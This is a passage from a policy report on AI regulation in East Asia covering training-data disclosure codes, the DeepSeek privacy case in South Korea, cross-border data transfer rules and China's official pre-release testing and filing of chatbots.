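- Companies publish a summary of each model, the types of data behind it, the names and purposes of their crawlers, and their measures to protect intellectual property. The measures include obeying robots.txt, respecting paywalls and avoiding pirate sites.
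- Someone who is taking or preparing legal action over a work can ask whether the training data include a given web address.
- A user whose AI-generated picture or text resembles existing content can ask the same about the address of that content. The user must promise not to use the answer to start a lawsuit.

According to a footnote, companies are not expected to trace individual works under the code, so their answers are less specific than they sound. A novelist would learn whether a crawler had visited the website that carries her novel, which is useful evidence but does not prove that the model was trained on the novel.

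Five companies filed on 26 October 2026, the first day they could, according to *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a small Japanese news site. Google described its models and crawlers but declined to answer questions about individual web addresses. It argued that a model is not a database and does not store the addresses it learned from, that there is no reliable way to tell outsiders whether a given address was used, and that publication might expose trade secrets or security information. ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, also declined, because it does not hold the addresses its datasets were crawled from. SB Intuitions, which develops the Sarashina models, said it would answer within reasonable limits, depending on what records it had kept.

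Google's first reason is true but irrelevant, because the code covers the training data, and a developer can keep a list of the pages it collected whatever the finished model stores. GB/T 45652-2025 calls for such a list. There is no public evidence of how many Chinese developers keep one, but about thirty organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business, put their names to the standard, which only makes sense if developers can keep such a list. The worry about trade secrets is more serious.

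According to the filing form, officials check only that a company is in business and has published its statement. They do not review whether the statement fits the code. A company whose only explanation is that it has no system for answering must also say when it will have one. But under the August draft, a company's explanation is sufficient if it gives grounds for calling disclosure technically impossible.

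That leaves readers to put pressure on companies. This can work when the readers are investors, because a shareholder who dislikes an explanation can sell, but an illustrator cannot remove her drawings from a model. The code also discourages immediate criticism of a company merely for withholding an item, which weakens the only sanction available. Still, the published list lets anyone compare Google's answer with that of SB Intuitions, which was not possible before October.

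### South Korea's guides

South Korea has handled personal data and copyright in separate, non-binding guides. In July 2024 its Personal Information Protection Commission set out when developers may train on personal information that is already public. They can rely on a legitimate interest instead of each person's consent if that interest clearly outweighs the person's rights. The commission also suggested that developers publish their main data sources. The culture ministry's December 2023 copyright guide advised developers to get permission before training. In December 2025 the ministry presented a draft guide on when training might count as fair use. Courts decide fair use case by case, so a developer that trains without permission cannot yet know how much legal risk it is taking.

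The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds a modest duty for operators of high-impact AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. They must prepare a way to explain an overview of the training data, as far as technically possible. If the hospital chatbot fell into this category, the hospital could expect to be told roughly what kinds of data the chatbot was trained on. Unlike Japan's code, the Act gives authors no right to ask about a particular web address.

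### Trade secrets, lawsuits and the cost of tracing

Japan's government received 2,161 comments on the code in a consultation from December 2025 to January 2026, 99 of them from companies and other organisations, according to the official summary. Some commenters wanted the code to be compulsory. One argued that even limited disclosure is a good deterrent, and another that nobody can call an AI trustworthy if its developer cannot disclose what data it used and how it collected them.

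ABEJA and ten other Japanese AI companies objected to the scope of the code. In a joint opinion of January 2026, they pointed out that a business with nothing to do with AI would fall under the code as soon as it put a chatbot on its website. A hospital that did so would have to publish an account of a model it had bought from someone else. The August draft exempts an organisation whose chatbot draws only on its own data and serves only its own customers, but a hospital chatbot open to any visitor might still be covered. In an April statement to the government's expert panel, the companies also argued that the EU's AI Act has no counterpart to the code's right to ask about web addresses. The December 2025 draft named the EU law as a model, but the August draft does not.

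JANE, the business association that had opposed disclosure in 2017, was milder this time. It asked which article of Japan's AI law the code was based on and what would count as a good enough explanation. It also wanted companies to be able to use their existing annual reports instead of a new format.

These points reflect three general worries about disclosure. First, the choice and mix of data account for much of the difference in quality between models, so a full list would help competitors. Second, a list would help people bringing legal claims. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one American case over books, and companies that know of that settlement will hesitate to publish their sources. Third, tracing web data can be expensive, especially for a small developer that started from someone else's dataset and never had the web addresses.

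Recording the source of new data costs little. A web address of 100 characters for each of a billion pages takes up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Reconstructing the origin of old datasets is much harder and sometimes impossible, so a rule that applied only to data collected after a certain date would avoid most of the expense.

Disclosing only a summary of the training data is the usual way to protect trade secrets, as in Japan's first principle. A summary can show that a model was trained on medical journals and patient forums without revealing the proportions. It is little help to a tester, who has to compare individual items to find out whether the heart attack test was in the training data. The tester needs confidential access to the data. China's examiners have something similar, since they can inspect contracts and draw samples that competitors never see.

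Confidential access doesn't help an author, because the examiner will not tell her what is in the files. The worry that disclosure will lead to lawsuits is hard to answer here, since some of those lawsuits would be justified and disclosure is meant to make them possible. The August draft notes that Japanese courts can already order a company to produce documents, but an author has to sue first and may not know whom to sue. A reasonable system would probably combine public summaries, confidential access for testers, and answers to authors who can show a specific resemblance. Japan has the summaries and, where companies agree, the answers, while China has confidential access for testers.

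### What developers disclose in practice

The best evidence on what developers actually disclose comes from an American project, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company earns one point for each piece of information it discloses in enough detail. Twenty indicators concern data, such as the five largest sources of licensed data, the crawler's name, the mix of languages and whether any outsider has access to the data. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

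Developers scored an average of 41 out of 100 for transparency, down from 58 in 2024, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The fall partly reflects a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and the team had tightened others.

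The Chinese scores also need careful interpretation. Neither company submitted a report, so the researchers compiled the information with the help of an AI agent, and a Chinese-speaking team member read the Chinese documents. Companies that wrote their own reports generally scored higher. Baidu and 01.AI declined to take part, and Zhipu AI did not reply. The index therefore covers two of China's many developers, both scored for models from the first half of 2025. It includes no company from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Hong Kong.

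Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, but people can learn little about training data from an open model. A downloaded model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can read a list of sources from them. Meta, which also released its model openly, scored about as low, and the three companies averaged 30.

Secrecy about data is common among American and European companies too. Of the 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs, Mistral and Midjourney earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces alone to improve transparency on many of these topics.

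The Chinese standard on training data took effect on 1 November 2025, after the team had collected its information, so the index cannot show whether the standard changed anything. Even full compliance would barely raise the scores, because the index counts only public information and the standard mainly requires records that developers keep internally. On one indicator, none of the 13 companies adequately measured and disclosed how far their training data overlap with the tests whose results they report.

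## Following personal data across borders

Fung's complaint about "dataflow" also applies to the words people type into a chatbot. If a woman in Seoul describes her chest pain to a chatbot that a company runs from mainland China, two laws apply to her message. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act binds foreign companies that offer services to people in Korea, and China's Personal Information Protection Law binds anyone who handles personal data inside China, wherever the person concerned lives. Both laws rely largely on requiring the company to inform users, usually in a privacy policy.

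### One prompt from Seoul

The table follows her message from her phone to the next version of the model. Article numbers refer to those two laws unless the table names another text.

| Step | What the company must tell her | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | What it collects, why and for how long; it must ask separately for consent to use health details | Articles 15, 23 and 30 | Articles 17, 29 and 30 |
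| Storage in China | In Korean law, the country where it handles her data | Enforcement decree, Article 31 | No separate notice |
| Transfer to another company | Who receives the data, which data and why; Korean law adds the country, the timing and how to refuse | Articles 17 and 28-8 | Article 23, and Article 39 if the recipient is outside China |
| Contractors | In Korean law, the contractor's name and task | Articles 26 and 28-8 | No notice; Article 21 requires a contract and supervision |
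| Reuse for training | That training is one of the purposes | Articles 15 and 18 | Articles 14 and 17, and Article 7 of the 2023 measures on generative AI |

Lawyers disagree about whether sending a message from a user's phone in Europe to a server in China counts as a "transfer" of personal data. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) argues that under European Union law it does not, because the user gives her data directly to the foreign company and nobody in Europe exports it. The company must still explain what it does with the data and keep it secure. Some European regulators have treated such messages as illegal transfers.

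The rules also depend on whether the recipient is a contractor, which acts on the chatbot company's instructions, or a separate business with its own purposes. Korean law normally requires consent before a company sends data abroad to a separate business. The company only has to disclose the transfer if the recipient is a foreign contractor that the service can't operate without, so it has a reason to call every recipient a contractor.

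An amendment to the Korean rules on training takes effect on 9 March 2027 and will let companies use personal data to develop AI under a special provision, with the regulator's approval. Segye Ilbo (2026) reported in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* that the regulator published a draft decree with the safeguards on 23 November 2026. A company would have to put someone in charge of the data and destroy the data when it no longer needs them. Part of the decision would move from the woman in Seoul to a government body, which has more time to read the terms.

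She cannot learn from a privacy policy whether a state agency has read her message. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist intelligence work and keep it secret, so the company might not be allowed to tell her.

### The DeepSeek case

DeepSeek, an AI company from Hangzhou, launched its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January 2025. Its privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English. The policy did not include the company's procedure for destroying personal data or contact details for its privacy officer. Under the policy, the company collected users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms".

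South Korea's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), wrote to DeepSeek's headquarters and on 7 February urged the public to be careful, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek*. DeepSeek had no representative in Korea, so the commission had to email its questions. Within days, the commission found that the app was passing data to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

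Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reported that the commission judged repairs would take a long time and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February. The company acknowledged at the time that it had given too little thought to Korean privacy law, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). As far as the commission knew, DeepSeek had not suspended its service voluntarily in any other country. But people who already had the app could still use it, and anyone could use the service through a web browser. The commission could only advise users not to enter personal information.

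It announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies without asking the users or mentioning it in its privacy policy. CADE's *Privacy violations* puts at least three of the recipients in China and one in the United States. One recipient, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, is a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. It received information about users' devices, networks and apps, and also the full text of their prompts.

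DeepSeek replied that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance and that DeepSeek had sent it the data to improve security and the user interface. The commission answered that neither purpose required whole prompts. It was right to focus on what data was needed, regardless of how Volcano Engine was classified. A security contractor may need to know that a phone made 500 requests in a minute, but it doesn't need to read a prompt in which the phone's owner mentions chest pain.

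DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April, 54 days after the suspension, so the suspension itself apparently did not end the transfer of existing users' prompts.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) gives the fullest account of the other findings. DeepSeek trained its models on what users typed, as its competitors did, but unlike them it offered no way to opt out until 17 March. It said it had never recorded keystrokes and had written the clause about them while still designing the service. It had no safeguards for children under 14 but introduced age checks during the investigation.

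The commission then issued two sets of recommendations. Under the first, which dealt with clear violations, DeepSeek had to find a legal basis for sending data abroad, have the prompts it had already sent to Volcano Engine deleted, and publish a privacy policy in Korean. If it accepted these recommendations within ten days, they would have the force of an official order, and it would have to report on its progress within 60 days. The second set dealt with less clear violations, and included improving security, deleting children's data and appointing a proper representative in Korea.

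Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they stopped. The new Korean policy let users refuse the transfer of their data. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that it accepted them "partially". The two accounts may be compatible, since only the first set of recommendations could become binding.

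The commission promised at least two follow-up reviews. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, when the commission presented its findings in the final round of a competition for good public administration. It is hard to check from Seoul whether a company in Beijing has deleted data, so the commission probably had to rely on documents that DeepSeek supplied.

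After its latest check, the commission told DeepSeek and four other companies on 9 September 2026 to improve how they handle privacy requests, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신* (2026). DeepSeek had answered Korean users in Chinese, Tesla's Korean company had answered in English, and Wrtn, a Korean AI company, had not answered at all. The Korean representatives of OpenAI and Nike told callers to write to an email address, but nobody replied from it. All five companies had channels for requests that did not work in practice, and the commission could discover this only by trying them.

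Other governments in the region acted mainly to protect their own files. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea all restricted DeepSeek on government devices. Japan's privacy regulator also told the public in a February 2025 notice that DeepSeek stores data in China, where the data is subject to Chinese law.

### China's three routes out

China regulates the opposite journey much more closely. A company that wants to send personal data out of the mainland may need one of three things:

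- **A security assessment.** The CAC examines why the company is sending the data, how sensitive they are, what the recipient will do with them and what the law is like in the recipient's country. An approval lasts three years.
- **A standard contract.** The company and the foreign recipient sign a text that the CAC has written. The company assesses the risks itself and files both documents with the regulator.
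- **A certificate.** An approved body checks the company's and the recipient's handling of the data. The CAC and the market regulator issued rules for this route in October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. A certificate also lasts three years.

The number of people concerned decides which route applies. The count starts afresh each 1 January.

| Data the company sends abroad in a year | What it needs |
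|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |
| Ordinary personal data on 100,000 to just under 1 million people | Contract or certificate |
| Sensitive personal data on fewer than 10,000 people | Contract or certificate |
| Ordinary data on 1 million people or more, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |
| "Important data", or any personal data from an operator of critical infrastructure | Security assessment |

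If a clinic in Shanghai uses a chatbot whose servers are in Osaka, it sends its patients' symptoms abroad. Symptoms are sensitive data, so the clinic needs a contract or a certificate from the first patient, unless an exemption applies, and the CAC's approval once it reaches 10,000 patients. A shop that sends only names and email addresses could serve up to 99,999 customers without a contract, certificate or approval. In every case, the clinic or shop must tell people in China who the foreign recipient is and how to exercise their rights against it.

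These limits date from March 2024 and are much looser than the earlier ones. Until then, a company needed at least a contract or a certificate to send even one employee's address to its head office abroad. It needed an assessment once it had exported ordinary data on 100,000 people since the start of the previous year. Foreign companies complained about the cost and delay while foreign investment in China was falling, and in August 2023 the State Council promised to make transfers easier. The 2024 rules also exempt data that a company must send to perform a contract with the person, such as a hotel booking, and staff records that a multinational needs to manage its employees.

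Another exemption covers the data of the woman in Seoul. A company that collects personal data abroad, processes it in China and sends it out again does not have to use any of the three routes, provided that no Chinese personal data or important data is added. China therefore places few obstacles in the way of a Chinese chatbot with foreign users.

The main uncertainty is over "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if leaked. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes how companies have struggled to tell which of their data qualify. The CAC has referred them to a national standard and, since 2024, has let them assume that data are not important unless an authority has said that they are. By March 2025, the CAC had completed 298 assessments. Seven of the 44 that involved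 important data failed. Refusals are therefore fairly uncommon, though the figures leave out companies that kept their data in China to avoid an assessment.

### Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong

Article 28 of Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information gives a company three ways to send personal data to someone abroad. It can get each person's consent, after naming the country and describing that country's privacy law and the recipient's safeguards. It can send the data without consent to a country whose protection Japan recognises as equivalent, so far only those in the European Economic Area and Britain. It can also send the data without consent to a recipient that commits to Japanese standards, for example in a contract, but must then check on the recipient regularly.

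The LINE affair shows why the duty to name the country receiving personal data is useful. In March 2021 users of LINE, Japan's most popular messaging app, learned that engineers at a Chinese affiliate had been able to see their personal data, and that LINE kept their pictures and videos in South Korea. The privacy policy had mentioned transfers abroad without naming either country. LINE cut off the Chinese engineers' access and moved the data to Japan.

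Japan's privacy regulator set out plans for another revision of the Act in January 2026. It proposed fining companies that profit from serious violations, a measure business groups had lobbied against for years. It also proposed dropping the consent requirement for data that companies use only to produce statistics, a category that would include some AI development.

South Korea used to depend more heavily on consent for transfers of personal data abroad. Since September 2023, a company has also been able to rely on a certificate that the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) recognises, or on the commission's finding that a country offers equivalent protection. The commission made its first such finding in September 2025, for the EU. It can also order a company to stop sending data abroad.

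Later amendments to Korea's data protection law mostly aim to ensure that someone can be held responsible. Since October 2025, a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary must normally appoint that subsidiary as its representative and supervise it. The September 2026 check on OpenAI and Nike tested how well such representatives work. Changes in force since 11 September 2026 give privacy officers more power and make the chief executive ultimately responsible for protecting personal data, as 방 (2026) explains in *700~800명 지정CPO들 '권한' 강화...CEO는 '책임' 강화*. Chief executives may be more likely to ask where the data go if they can be blamed for a leak.

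Hong Kong has had a rule on foreign transfers since 1995 but has never brought it into force. Section 33 of its Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance would forbid transfers to places without similar protection, with some exceptions. Companies must currently tell people why they collect their data and what classes of recipients may get them, but a description as broad as "service providers" can be enough. A patient in Hong Kong may therefore learn much less about a chatbot's contractors than a patient in Seoul. The privacy commissioner recommends model contract clauses for transfers, but companies don't have to use them.

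Hong Kong has a special arrangement with the mainland. Since December 2023, companies in Hong Kong and nine cities in Guangdong province have been able to transfer personal data between the two under a simpler standard contract, with no limit on the number of people whose data they send. The recipient may not pass the data to anyone outside the area. A hospital in Shenzhen could send 20,000 patients' records to Hong Kong this way, but would need a security assessment to send them to Tokyo.

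The commissioner also checks how organisations use AI. PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026) presents the latest round of checks as supporting both safer AI and the policy of spreading AI through the economy.

### Free flow with trust

Japan has tried to bring such rules closer together. In January 2019 its prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed "Data Free Flow with Trust" at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The proposal was to protect personal data and trade secrets carefully while letting anonymous data about medicine, industry or traffic move freely. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies, including China, took up the phrase in Osaka that June. The G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, later set up a partnership at the OECD to work on practical obstacles, such as the difficulty companies have in finding out what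 each country's law requires.

None of this is binding. It was easy for China to agree because the phrase lets each government decide whom it trusts, and the hard part is that the Japanese and Chinese governments decide differently.

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) certificate is more concrete. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei"), the United States, Canada, Singapore and the Philippines founded the forum behind it in 2022, and Australia and Mexico have since joined. Mainland China and Hong Kong do not take part, although the system grew out of an older one under Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), to which both belong. The forum began issuing its own certificates in June 2025. A PIPC press release from that month presents the system as a way for Korean businesses to expand beyond the Asia-Pacific region.

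To get a certificate, a company applies to an approved body in its own jurisdiction. The body checks the company's policies and practices against 50 requirements. It asks, for instance, whether the company tells people why it collects their data, whether it limits itself to that purpose, how it protects the data, and how it makes sure that contractors do the same. The company has to renew the certificate every year.

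In Japan, a foreign recipient with a CBPR certificate counts as meeting Japanese standards, so a hospital in Tokyo can send it patients' data without asking each patient to agree to a foreign transfer. Elsewhere, local law still applies in full. South Korea built its own certificate route around a domestic scheme, ISMS-P, and the EU does not accept CBPR certificates at all. A Chinese export certificate does not establish compliance elsewhere either, because it shows that a company meets Chinese rules. Both certificates cover only how a company handles data, not whether a chatbot's advice is safe.

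### Protection or exclusion

Governments in the region justify most of these rules as protection for users. Critics suspect that the rules are also meant to keep data at home and foreign competitors out. The Korea Times (2025) reported that when the PIPC suspended DeepSeek's downloads, Beijing urged "relevant countries" not to politicise technology. In April, China's foreign ministry denied that the country makes companies collect or store data illegally.

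The commission's conduct mostly supports the first view. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, pointed out that ChatGPT also sends data abroad and that DeepSeek's fault was doing so without telling users or asking them. The commission did not require DeepSeek to keep Korean data in Korea. Its chairman, Ko Hak-su, said at a briefing in March 2025 that people should be encouraged to use open-source AI models, according to Asia Business Daily. These include DeepSeek's models, which a Korean hospital can run on its own computers without sending prompts to China.

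South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) has acted against American and Korean companies as well as Chinese ones. In 2022 it fined Google and Meta a total of about 100 billion won. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* covers both its 2024 fine on AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, and its penalty for Kakao Pay, a Korean company that had sent data on about 40 million people to Alipay in China. The commission also ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model it had built with those data. In July 2026 the commission fined TikTok 10.3 billion won for collecting data on what users did on other companies' sites and apps, according to The Korea Times' *TikTok fined $7 mil. for unlawful collection of user data for ads* (2026). It also took corrective measures against Apple over recordings of people talking to Siri.

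There is some evidence on the other side. The commission's earlier inspection of six AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, took about five months, and all six stayed available, whereas DeepSeek's downloads stopped after one month. DeepSeek had worse failings at the start, including undisclosed transfers of whole prompts, so the difference doesn't prove bias. But Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Vice Chairman* quotes Choi Jang-hyuk, the commission's second-ranking official, as saying that transfers to foreign servers are now commonplace and are a problem with China because "trust based on transparency is lacking". He was referring to Chinese laws that require companies to hand data to the authorities, a problem DeepSeek cannot fix with a better privacy policy.

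DeepSeek got back into Korean app stores by changing specific practices, including letting users refuse to have their prompts used for training and ending the transfer of those prompts. It has no comparable way to get back onto government computers, because the objection there is to its home country. Those bans may still be sensible, since an official's prompts could reveal a great deal and a government doesn't have to prove a leak before it takes precautions. But the bans are based on national security, and openness about data flows plays little part in them beyond supplying the reason.

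Openness can even count against a company. DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored data in China, which helped to set off the investigations. It did not mention Volcano Engine, and the commission had to discover that itself. If disclosure leads to a ban while concealment leads only to a recommendation to improve, companies will have a reason to hide what they do with data. A regulator can reduce this danger by punishing undisclosed transfers more heavily than disclosed ones.

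The LINE case is harder to classify. In late 2023 hackers obtained about half a million records from LINE's operator through a contractor of Naver's cloud business. Naver, a South Korean internet company, owned half of the operator's parent company. Japan's communications ministry told the operator to separate its systems from Naver's, an obvious remedy, and to review Naver's stake. Many South Koreans saw the second request as an attempt to take a successful business away from its Korean owner. Naver kept its shares for the time being, and it is hard to see how selling them would have made anyone's messages safer.

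China goes furthest in excluding foreign services. It blocks ChatGPT, and several Naver and Kakao services do not work there, regardless of their privacy policies. Its data export rules protect people in some ways. For example, a patient in Shanghai has a right to know who receives her data in Osaka. But the strictest controls are meant to protect the state, and they apply to "important data", which need not be about any person.

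Christakis and Raj add that strict enforcement against a Chinese company can benefit its American competitors, even if the regulator doesn't intend it to. They are writing about Europe, where Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force after a year. Their point applies less to South Korea, which let DeepSeek return and has strong AI companies of its own. Chinese companies seem to have accepted the Korean rules as a condition of entering the market. Southern Metropolis Daily's *中国企业出海韩国第一关* (August 2026) called compliance on data transfers the first hurdle for Chinese businesses going to South Korea and advised them to prepare for it early.

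## Official testing before release in China

A Chinese company must satisfy officials before it offers a chatbot to the public at home. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs two procedures, which English-language accounts often confuse because both are called *bei'an* (备案), or "filing". The older one covers algorithms and is largely a formality. The newer one covers generative AI services for the public, and officials test the product before accepting the filing.

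### The older algorithm filing

The duty to file algorithms began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that rank search results, choose videos or assign deliveries to couriers. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilisation". A company has ten working days after launch to submit the algorithm's name, type and use, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. In January 2023 a second set of rules extended the duty to software that generates text, pictures or sound.

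The idea may go back to a 2016 outcry over a student who had died after bogus treatment he found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's main search engine. The legal academic Liu Deliang then called for a registry of algorithms, arguing that nobody outside Baidu could tell whether it had tampered with search results for money. Matt Sheehan describes this in a Carnegie Endowment paper on the origins of China's AI rules.

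The public entries are short and non-technical. Meituan, a food delivery company, wrote in its entry that its algorithm makes four estimates of a delivery time and uses the longest. The CAC also collects lists of training datasets, which it keeps private as trade secrets. Officials may have struggled to use this material at first. When they met with ByteDance, its staff had to explain the company's algorithms with metaphors, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Sheehan cites.

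### From self-assessment to published list

Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI only requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. The CAC nevertheless built a second, much harder filing alongside the old one, which the Measures had not announced. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, describes it best, drawing on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. One of the lawyers said that "practice started first" and that formal law-making might follow.

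Suppose the developer of the hospital chatbot has fine-tuned its own model. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. It files the algorithm in the older system.
2. It tests the model and writes a self-assessment report on the results, the training data and the safeguards. The report can run to more than 100 pages.
3. It attaches its annotation rules, the instructions for people who label training examples. GB/T 45654-2025 requires separate rules for labels that teach the model a task and labels that teach it to answer safely. A second person must approve every safety label.
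4. It attaches a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which it should update every week.
5. It attaches the user agreement and a bank of test questions.
6. It opens test accounts so that the provincial office of the CAC can try the chatbot before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the developer adjusts the model and they try again, sometimes for several rounds.
7. Once the CAC is satisfied, the provincial office adds the service to a public list, and the CAC combines the provincial lists into a national one.

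The lawyers disagreed on some points. Some thought companies start the process, while others thought the CAC does so after the algorithm filing. Some said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said these offices only pass documents to Beijing. A few had heard that the CAC hires outside agencies to do the testing, but Bit Wise could not establish which ones.

If a chatbot simply calls a model that has already completed the filing, its developer follows a shorter process and registers with the local office. In either case, the chatbot must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on its product page.

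### The tests on a model's answers

Appendix B of GB/T 45654-2025 describes three tests of what a model produces.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, once with human reviewers and once with software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | It refuses at least 95% |
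| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | It refuses no more than 5% |

The 31 risks are the 29 that developers must look for in training data, plus two for services such as medicine and finance: gross inaccuracy and answers too unreliable to help the user. The 90% mark is also in the standard's main requirements, but the two refusal rates appear only in the appendix, which is formally for reference.

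The third test is needed because a chatbot that refused every question would get full marks on the other two. The questions a chatbot should answer cover China's political system, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A specialised model may leave out subjects unrelated to its work, but it must then refuse questions about them. For example, the hospital chatbot could decline to discuss the Qing dynasty if it did so consistently.

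The questions in all three tests come from banks that the developer compiles, although officials with a test account can presumably ask whatever they like. In the main text of the standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation also recommends that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. The standard does not require developers to use different questions for the final test, so a high score might reflect memorization.

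### A pass with 92 risky answers

Suppose reviewers ask the hospital chatbot 1,000 questions from the bank and find a listed risk in 92 of the answers. The other 908 (90.8%) are safe, so the model passes.

Patients should see risky answers less often than the 9.2% rate the reviewers found. Most questions in the bank are meant to provoke bad answers, whereas most patients ask about their symptoms. The standard also applies the 90% mark to the model's raw output, before keyword filters remove anything.

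Chance can affect whether a model near the limit passes. The standard error is √(0.092 × 0.908 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0091, so a 95% confidence interval for the share of risky answers runs from about 7.4% to 11.0%. A model that gave risky answers to 11% of such questions would still pass about one time in six. The test is fairly good at catching models that fall far short of the standard, since one that gave risky answers to 15% of the questions would practically never pass unless its developer had trained it on them.

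A more serious weakness is that all risky answers count the same. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on gross inaccuracy, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. The chatbot could get all ten wrong, telling people with heart attacks to lie down and wait, and still pass if no more than 90 of its other answers contained a listed risk. A hospital would want a separate pass mark for medical errors.

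The result also applies only to the version the reviewers tested. The standard requires the developer to repeat its own assessment after an important update but does not mention a new official test. However, Bit Wise found signs that the CAC stays in contact with companies after launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

### How many services have filed

The two procedures produce very different totals. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* cites a count of more than 6,000 algorithm filings, including 67 from Alibaba and three from DeepSeek. Officials have never tested the answers that many of these algorithms give.

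Far fewer generative AI services have completed the fuller filing. Bit Wise gives the figure for August 2024. The later figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports the one for December 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports the one for February 2026. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the October 2026 total.

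| Date | Generative services filed | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | No figure |
| End of December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local registrations are catching up with full filings. In September and October 2026, 224 applications registered locally, which is the shorter route, and 133 services completed the full filing. This makes sense if more companies are building on models that others have already filed, but it also means that a growing share of the products people use have not completed the full filing themselves.

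Foreign companies also file. Apple had completed the filing for its Apple Intelligence service on tablets and laptops by November 2026, according to a headline beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### What a filing costs

Vendors ask small firms for between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for help with the full filing. ChinaTalk's writer approached vendors on Taobao, a shopping site, posing as a student start-up from Peking University that had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen model. The first vendors broke off contact when he could not answer their technical questions. The conversations went further after he used the chatbot Claude to improve his story.

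One vendor promised to write the documents in 15 working days and estimated that the CAC would need about four more months to review them. According to ChinaTalk, the review usually takes two to five months, or up to a year in total if the company has to start again. In February 2026, Beijing's city government gave a lower average of two months, which it attributed to one-to-one guidance for companies (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)).

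The vendors' figures are useful but rough, because the writer never bought the service and vendors have a reason to make the paperwork sound difficult. One warned him that the documents in some industries run to more than 500 pages. The prices also leave out the largest expense for many firms, the time their engineers spend fixing the model, since the vendors only write the documents.

In the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an organisation that uses AI in fields such as medicine or education can reclaim up to half of what it pays for a model service through a subsidy, to a maximum of 5 million yuan. The area's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* requires, among other conditions, that the service has completed the CAC's filing. A hospital that could get half its money back would therefore have a strong reason to choose a filed chatbot.

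Larger firms sell testing as well as help with paperwork. RealAI offers monitoring after launch and adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unsafe output from a model. BotSmart sells tests of "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to grade other models' answers. NetEase, better known for computer games, has assessed Zhipu AI models for dangerous capabilities before release. RealAI and a NetEase company are also listed among the drafters of GB/T 45654-2025. They know the subject well, but they also gain if the filing becomes harder to complete without help.

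### Registration or licence

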